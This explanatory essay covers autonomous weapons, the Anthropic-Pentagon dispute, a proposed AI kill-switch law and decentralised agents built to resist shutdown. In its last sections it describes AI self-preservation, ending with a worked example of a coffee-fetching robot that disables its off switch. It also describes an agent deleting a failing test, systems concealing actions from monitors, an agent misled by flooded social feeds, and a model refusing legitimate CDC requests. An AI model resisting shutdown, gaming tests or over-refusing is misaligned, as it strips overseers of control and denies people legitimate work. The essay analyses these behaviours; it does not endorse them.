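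Ukraine's official position is that people make the final decision to attack. According to Small Wars Journal, the country also prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. This is hard to reconcile with the reports from January, unless the ban covers choosing a target but not steering towards it. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. According to Meduza, nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

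### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August the *New York Times* reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

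Ukrainian military officials, forensic investigators and drone experts reached that conclusion. They found no antennas on the Molniya drones they examined, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside such drones. The data were not encrypted, and officials said they included images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

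Reporters checked part of this themselves by photographing the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. The company said it does not sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely.

The computer alone does not show that a drone was choosing targets, because the same model could be used just for navigation. The code is much better evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Meduza points out that the *Times* article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kramer reports that the forensic team examined that wreckage and that officials described the chip used in the attack, whereas The Insider mentions Nvidia computers only in other Russian drones. The evidence that Russia was testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia is therefore stronger than the evidence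 that this drone was autonomous, although the drones in the group were probably all of the same kind, since none gave off radio signals.

How much of the targeting was left to the drone is also open to interpretation. According to the Ukrainian experts, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and select an object there to hit, most likely a propane tank. People therefore chose the place and probably the kind of object, leaving the drone to select the specific one. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

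The drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks, so the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad flying rather than a mistake about what to attack. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, but might also have seen people running and turned away, which nobody could do without a link.

Local air defence officials said Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects, such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. Even a drone that worked perfectly could therefore have blown up a petrol station with people nearby.

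Some experts argue that weapons ought to have AI because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit, whereas a drone could be built to recognise a bus and avoid it. This is a reasonable argument for giving weapons the ability to break off an attack, but designers can add that ability without removing the pilot's link.

### Mines that have to make themselves harmless

Governments dealt with a similar problem long before drones. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, and many drifted away. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred of its people, many of them after the war.

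The conference adopted a convention on submarine mines that explode on contact. It bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so if it misses.

These rules require a weapon to stop being dangerous once nobody controls it, which is the opposite of an autonomous drone's default. Anchored mines are an exception. They may remain armed with nobody in control, although the country that laid them must do its utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The delegates presumably accepted this because an anchored mine stays where it was laid, so the country can warn shipping.

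The convention also had a large loophole, since it applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Drifting mines are still a danger. In September 2022, one damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea, where Russia and Ukraine had blamed each other for loose mines. That mine would not have exploded if it had met the 1907 standard.

For land mines, governments later agreed on numbers. A protocol of 1996 covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, as well as those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. It requires two features:

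- Self-destruction: no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Self-deactivation: each mine needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. If the two features fail independently, the backup can fail in one case out of 100:

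10% × 1% = 1 in 1,000.

A fault common to both features would make the true figure worse, as with the spare channels in an aircraft. The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Many countries have gone further by joining a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

Neither the 1907 convention nor the 1996 protocol sets such limits for drones. The comparison with mines is also imperfect, because a sea mine can stay dangerous for decades, while a small drone's battery usually lasts less than an hour. But a drone that lands without exploding, as some of the Russian ones did, may leave a live warhead on the ground.

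The mine rules suggest a way to stop a weapon without letting the enemy stop it too. If a drone destroys itself when it loses contact, anyone who jams its radio link can destroy it. A timer that destroys the drone 20 minutes after launch needs no signal, so jamming can't set it off. Stuxnet's built-in end date worked in a similar way.

### What the Pentagon requires

American policy on autonomous weapons relies heavily on limits on time and area. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

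A jammed weapon cannot get further input from its operator, so it must end the attack once it has passed its limits. This rule does not require it to stop merely because it has lost contact, and it can carry on while it remains inside those limits.

The limits matter because a longer search gives a drone more opportunities for mistakes. Consider a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and whose camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. In half an hour it searches ten square kilometres. If there are two civilian vehicles in each square kilometre and the drone mistakes one in 100 for a military target, it has to judge 20 vehicles correctly. Unless it finds a real target first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is

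1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

With a limit of six minutes, the drone would see only four vehicles, and the chance would fall to about 4%. These numbers are made up, and a real drone's mistakes would probably not be independent, but a shorter search reduces the risk even with the same software.

The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version limited only time, and concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

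The previous version, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, dealt with lost communications more directly. It barred semi-autonomous weapons (those that attack only targets a person has selected) on unmanned craft from selecting and attacking new targets if they lost contact. Senior officials could still approve a weapon that fell outside this policy.

The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 directive drops that sentence. Instead, it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed has such a mode. The policy does not forbid such a drone, but would apparently require approval from three senior officials before development and from three before it enters service. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the directive also lists degraded communications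 as a possible cause of failure.

The directive requires protection against tampering and interference by unauthorised people, in proportion to the harm they could do. It also requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn functions on and off, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Designers thus have to make a weapon that is easy for its operators to stop but hard for the enemy to stop, which resembles the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear weapons. While the radio link works, encryption can help the weapon distinguish its operators' commands from the enemy's. Once the link is cut, the operators have to rely on the limits they set before launch.

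The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover mines, the weapons for which governments have agreed the most precise rules on self-destruction.

In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum on national security and AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews, to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported.

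Senator Ruben Gallego was worried that the Pentagon would revise its directive on autonomous weapons too hastily. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) praised the existing rules because they limit where the weapons operate and let people terminate their use. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment or reduced human judgement. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the limits on time and area will remain.

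### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 1996 mines protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, where many hoped to begin negotiating a binding protocol.

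JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states work by consensus, and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, an expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

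Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed overnight. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold is critical of the outcome, but JURIST's account of the final decision agrees with his.

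The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

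A binding protocol might not have settled what a jammed drone may do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing a week before the conference, criticised the experts' latest report on this point. The report covered human control before and during a weapon's use, but once the enemy jams a drone, the only human control left is the decisions people made before launch. A commander might then escape blame for an attack that nobody watched or specifically intended. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants states held responsible for fielding unpredictable weapons and the companies that build them held liable.

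Others argue that commanders are already responsible for what their weapons do and for the precautions they take beforehand. On that view, a commander who sends a drone to search a busy street for an hour has made a bad decision at launch, whether or not the link later fails. Proving that could still be difficult if the drone kept no record or the enemy has the wreckage.

The expert group could borrow from the mines protocol by limiting how long a drone may search without a link, or how often its self-destruction may fail. Inspectors could not easily check software that an army can change overnight, but they could test recovered drones, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia. Russia and the United States would both have to agree to any such rule, because the group must also work by consensus.

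## Who may switch off an AI system that a military depends on

Once a drone has lost its radio link, nobody can call it back. A military can more easily stop an AI model that runs on its own computers, but the company that built the model may also be able to interfere with it. In 2026, different parts of the American government wanted opposite things from such companies. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from its supply chain, partly because it feared the company would disable Claude during an operation. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), which would let the government fine large AI companies up to $2 million a day if they could not shut down their systems.

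### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. It is her ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought.

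In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on how it could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon has its own limits on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, but its officials can grant approvals and rewrite the directive, whereas they could not change Anthropic's terms without the company's consent.

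The two restrictions were written into the agreement, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the agreement.

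On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out.

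### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the case against the company in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that it could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one such operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts linked this complaint to the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

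In a court filing on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration, in which he dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of new versions of the model.

Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it as Microsoft patches Windows, so the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and no visibility into deployed models. The government did not rebut this evidence in Judge Lin's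 court.

If Anthropic is right, the Pentagon already had sole control over switching off its own copies of Claude. But a supplier can still cause trouble by refusing to provide the next version or by training it to decline certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Still, an accidental refusal could be as bad as a deliberate one for a soldier waiting for an answer.

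### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
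| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The judges upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and does not cover openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Many suppliers could put something harmful in an update, so the government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

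Lin did not believe that this distrust explained what the government had done. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for companies essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had started deploying it. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

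The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker reports that they also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates.

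At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas proposed setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch. He said the Pentagon would still be concerned because "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

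Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something, so a company could do both with good motives. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority answered the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Pentagon could protect itself by keeping an old version, the majority said, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In his account,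 the model's training could cause the shutdown without anyone at Anthropic triggering it.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim that had succeeded before Judge Lin. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. But it had "no quarrel" with her reading of how the narrower law defines a supply chain risk.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

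Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the 2018 law, so she read it as covering only subversive acts that rely on deception. She believed Congress had not meant it to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

She also argued that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce its terms would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if the Pentagon found those terms too restrictive (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares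 her concern.

The majority is right that a supplier has great influence over a model it keeps retraining, but so does every company that sells frequently updated AI, including those the Pentagon kept. Anthropic differed from them in having refused a contract term. Henderson's dissent better explains what happens when the government can treat such a refusal as a security threat.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander cannot plan around a model without knowing which tasks it will refuse. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Pentagon could have met much of his concern by simply not buying Claude, but it also worried about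 contractors that had built Claude into their own products. The majority accepted that investigating every use by each contractor would be slow and uncertain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

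### Could testing settle the matter?

Both sides relied on the fact that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. How much the testing protects the Pentagon depends on what the Pentagon tests for.

Suppose a new version refuses a small fraction *p* of ordinary military tasks. The chance that testers see no refusals in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, they can be 95% confident that

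*p* < 3/*n*, approximately.

After 3,000 tasks without a refusal, testers could conclude that the model refuses fewer than one task in 1,000. A military command that gave the model 10,000 tasks a day might still see up to ten refusals daily. That rate may be acceptable for summarising reports, but not for guiding air defences.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Testers can probably make the tasks similar enough to catch a model that is generally too cautious. Sabotage would be much harder to catch, because a malicious supplier could train the model to fail only in a rare situation that testers would be unlikely to try. The government raised this danger, which it called "model poisoning", in Judge Lin's court, but it had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this.

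Testing gives the Pentagon time. If a new version performs badly, the Pentagon can keep the old one while it looks for another supplier. The old model will gradually fall behind those that rivals use, but it will not stop halfway through an operation because of a dispute over the new one. A second supplier's model, already installed, would help more, provided it did not refuse the same tasks as the first.

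### Europe's version of the worry

European governments have had much the same worry about the United States. In March 2025 it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Ukrainians also lost access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government service. People in countries that had ordered the American F-35 fighter began to ask whether the United States could disable those aircraft too. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was "more than just a rumour", but that withholding the data the aircraft needs for its missions would be much simpler.

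The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 said in March 2025, "There is no kill switch." Switzerland's defence ministry said that nobody could block its aircraft remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 is not a remote-controlled aircraft, but acknowledged that it depends on a worldwide supply of spare parts.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but they only rule out the fastest way of stopping the aircraft. An F-35 needs parts, new software and regular updates to the files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles, and the United States controls much of the supply. An air force that lost this support could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working aircraft and increasingly outdated information about the enemy.

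In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that the owners of an F-35 could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone to get around the manufacturer's software restrictions. He did not explain how, and even if Europeans managed it, they would still need parts for the aircraft.

Ukraine lost its satellite images immediately because someone else ran the service. An F-35 without support declines over weeks or months rather than immediately, because its owner has the aircraft. Similarly, Anthropic cannot stop a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's computers, but it can cut off a customer whose requests go to computers Anthropic controls.

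### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu's bill is mainly about AI that companies run for their customers. He introduced it because of a safety incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The bill had not become law by early December.

It would apply to a company that meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
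- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions every year. Anthropic would almost certainly qualify, since evidence in Judge Lin's case indicated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 alone because of the government's measures.

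Each company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

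The government could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
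- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

This provision of the bill would cover interference with a shutdown instruction even if the interference caused no damage. The bill does not require the interference to come from the AI, so an employee who deliberately blocked a lawful shutdown might also trigger the provision. The bill also does not define whose instructions are lawful, so if a supplier and a military customer gave conflicting orders, the government would first have to decide which of them was the authorised operator.

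None of this applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense, because researchers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a company that had to report every success as an incident might stop looking. But it also means the government could not use the emergency power because of a test result, even one showing that a model already in public use would probably resist shutdown. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applies if a model escapes from that environment during a test.

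A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the government ordered a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if officials did not answer within five days. The company could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the court that ruled against Anthropic.

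A company that violates the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine could be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. Such a company might choose to pay for a few days rather than obey an order it thought was wrong, although the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

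California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including of training. After people who publish their models openly objected that they could not recall downloaded copies, legislators limited the requirement to models and copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

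### What "off" means for a hosted model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer uses them. A popular hosted model runs as many copies on thousands of chips, often in several data centres. An operator can disconnect a chip or a whole data centre, the two levels that Feldgoise and colleagues describe. The operator can also stop a model through software while the hardware keeps running, as the bill would require.

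| What the operator switches off | Who loses service | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One account | One customer | The model, for everyone else |
| The model's hosted service | All its customers | Other models, and copies that someone else runs |
| One chip or group of chips | Users of any program on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| A whole data centre | Everyone who relies on it | Copies in other data centres |

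Suspending an account does the least collateral damage, but only helps if the company has identified the right one. Disconnecting a data centre works even if nobody knows which account or program is responsible, and should still work if the AI has interfered with the software controls. But it could also cut off a hospital that runs unrelated software there. Licensed AI chips, if anyone builds them, would add a way to stop the hardware without the data centre's cooperation.

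If an AI agent has started a program on a customer's computer, that program can keep running even after the hosted service is completely shut down. Someone may also have stolen the model's weights. The bill requires the company to preserve the weights, so the model would still exist after nobody was running it. Investigators could then study it, and the company could restart it if the alarm was false.

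The government has already forced a company to take hosted models offline without any such law. On 12 June 2026, it imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Less than four months earlier, the government had punished Anthropic partly because the company might switch off a model. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #173* that the administration's stated reason for the controls was a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way around its safeguards, and that the shutdown caused havoc. The models returned on 1 July.

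### Copies that a military runs itself

Lieu's bill does not mention the armed forces. It neither exempts military systems nor requires suppliers to be able to access them. The Pentagon would not count as a covered company, because it does not earn $500 million from selling AI, but its suppliers could.

The difficult requirement is that a company be able to "shut down" its technology. If this covers only the service the company runs, Anthropic could comply without touching the Pentagon's copies of the model. If it covers every copy, Anthropic would have to build the remote switch it told two courts it did not have. The Pentagon would presumably then refuse to install the model, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it could cite the switch as a supply chain risk.

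The narrower reading seems more natural because the bill defines covered companies by the services they host. But the department writing the rules would have to consider both how companies make their weights available and the need to cover work on national security capabilities. It could therefore address military copies.

Under the narrower reading, the two demands mostly stop conflicting. Whoever runs a copy would be responsible for stopping it, so the supplier would control shutdown of its hosted service and the military would control shutdown of copies on its own computers. This protects an operation from a supplier that changes its mind. But if commanders wrongly kept a dangerous system running, the supplier could only warn them or refuse to provide the next version.

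A military that uses a supplier's hosted service could still lose access, because an emergency order might stop the model for every customer at once, including soldiers in the middle of an operation. The bill would require the company to notify them only "to the extent practicable", so a commander who relied on the service would need a backup.

### Objections to a required switch

Reber objects to kill switches in chips because attackers could use them. That objection is weaker for hosted models, since any company that runs one can already close accounts or stop its servers. Lieu's bill would mainly require companies to keep those controls working. An attacker could still try to forge an emergency order from the government, so the company would need a reliable way to verify such orders.

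The emergency power may also come too late, because officials cannot use it until an incident has occurred, and it may take them days to establish that one has. An AI system that was copying itself to other computers could spread much faster than that. The bill partly deals with this by telling the department to consider requiring graduated measures when there is a "credible risk", but those measures would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

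The definition of loss of control is also very broad. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make a failing software test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The government's response would have to be proportionate, so the incident should not justify shutting down the whole model. But the company might be offline for a week before officials considered its objection.

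This matters more if officials might misuse the power. Judge Lin found that the government had invoked national security to punish a critic, and although the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, a company on bad terms with the administration would have reason to worry. The government also already has considerable power over AI releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes June's export controls, and the limits OpenAI accepted on another model at the government's request, as part of a de facto licensing system. A law that required a specific incident and allowed an appeal could restrain officials more than improvised export orders do, but only if the government used it instead of those orders, which Lieu's bill does not require.

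The British government has refused a similar demand. A British off switch would be less powerful than an American one, because American companies run many of the leading models and can run them from abroad. Britain could order a company to stop serving British users or close a data centre on its own soil, but it would need American help to stop the same model in Virginia. If British hospitals or armed forces relied on that model, cutting off access might hurt Britain more than it hindered the AI.

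## AI agents built to resist shutdown, and agents that learn to

Lieu's bill would let the government step in if anything, including an AI system itself, interferes with a lawful order to shut the system down. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions with little supervision. It can be hard to stop because someone built it that way, or because it is pursuing a goal that it could not achieve once it was off, even though nobody asked it to protect itself.

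An agent that resists shutdown because of its goal may prevent its own designers from switching it off, and they may not find out until they try.

### Agents that nobody is supposed to control

The owner or the model's supplier can easily stop most AI agents, because they run on a company's servers and rely on a model that a company hosts. Some people deliberately give up that control by putting an agent on a decentralised network of computers that belong to many people, and arranging for only the agent to hold the keys to its cryptocurrency. The agent can then pay for its own computing, and its creator cannot take its money or change its instructions.

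To find out why anyone would want this, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and studied recordings of ten public talks. The main motive was distrust of the people who would otherwise be in control. A founder who holds a project's cryptocurrency can sell it all and disappear, but if the agent holds the keys, one developer said, "it won't be dumped". Others disliked the concentration of power in centralised systems, or wanted payments and votes that anyone could check. One wanted an agent that would keep carrying out a group's policy without anybody getting up at 3 a.m. to approve a payment.

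The owners therefore lock themselves out, much as a bank does when it fits a time lock to its safe. Investors do not have to rely on a founder's honesty, because the founder cannot take the money.

They do have to trust the agent, which worries Hu and colleagues because language models make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them. In one experiment, people flooded an agent's social media feed with posts until it behaved as if it owned a token it did not own. The operator of an ordinary agent could stop it and correct the error. Decentralised agents have no kill switch by default, and adding one would bring back the human control that their owners wanted to remove.

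It is also unclear who would be liable if such an agent caused harm. Those who might be liable include the developer, the people whose computers run the agent and the investors who hold its tokens. One developer thought their team remained legally responsible for an agent because the team could still switch it off. If courts took that view, developers could reduce their liability by removing the off switch, and the law should not encourage that.

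Some creators have had second thoughts. In 2024, the artist Andy Ayrey launched Truth Terminal, a chatbot that ran its own Twitter account and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans created a token whose value reached $1 billion that December. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the chatbot's assets and guide its development.

Few of these agents are currently as hard to stop as their owners might like. One interviewee said that most would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the servers and models it relies on. An agent that pays its own running costs also stops when its money runs out. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found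 that most of the identities in a public registry of agents never became active. On the Ethereum network, 53% of the registered identities lacked the link that should lead to the agent's details.

This may change. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls agents that can pay for and extend their own operation a "near-term possibility". It would be sensible to decide how to stop such agents before they exist, and the interviews contain two ideas. The developers of one platform, Spore.fun, added a switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. But market value measures popularity, so a profitable agent could do a lot of damage and keep running. Another interviewee suggested a group of people who could freeze an agent together. This would prevent a single founder from running off with the money, but the group might be slow to act or conspire.

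### Why a goal can be enough

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a useful step towards almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts the argument and includes co-author Stuart Russell's summary of it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch as many cups of coffee as possible. It can fetch ten today, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, so on average it will fetch nine. Disabling the switch would take as long as fetching half a cup, leaving time for 9.5 cups, so the robot disables it. This calculation involves no fear or will to live. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1%, the robot would fetch 9.9 cups on average with the switch intact, so it would leave the switch alone.

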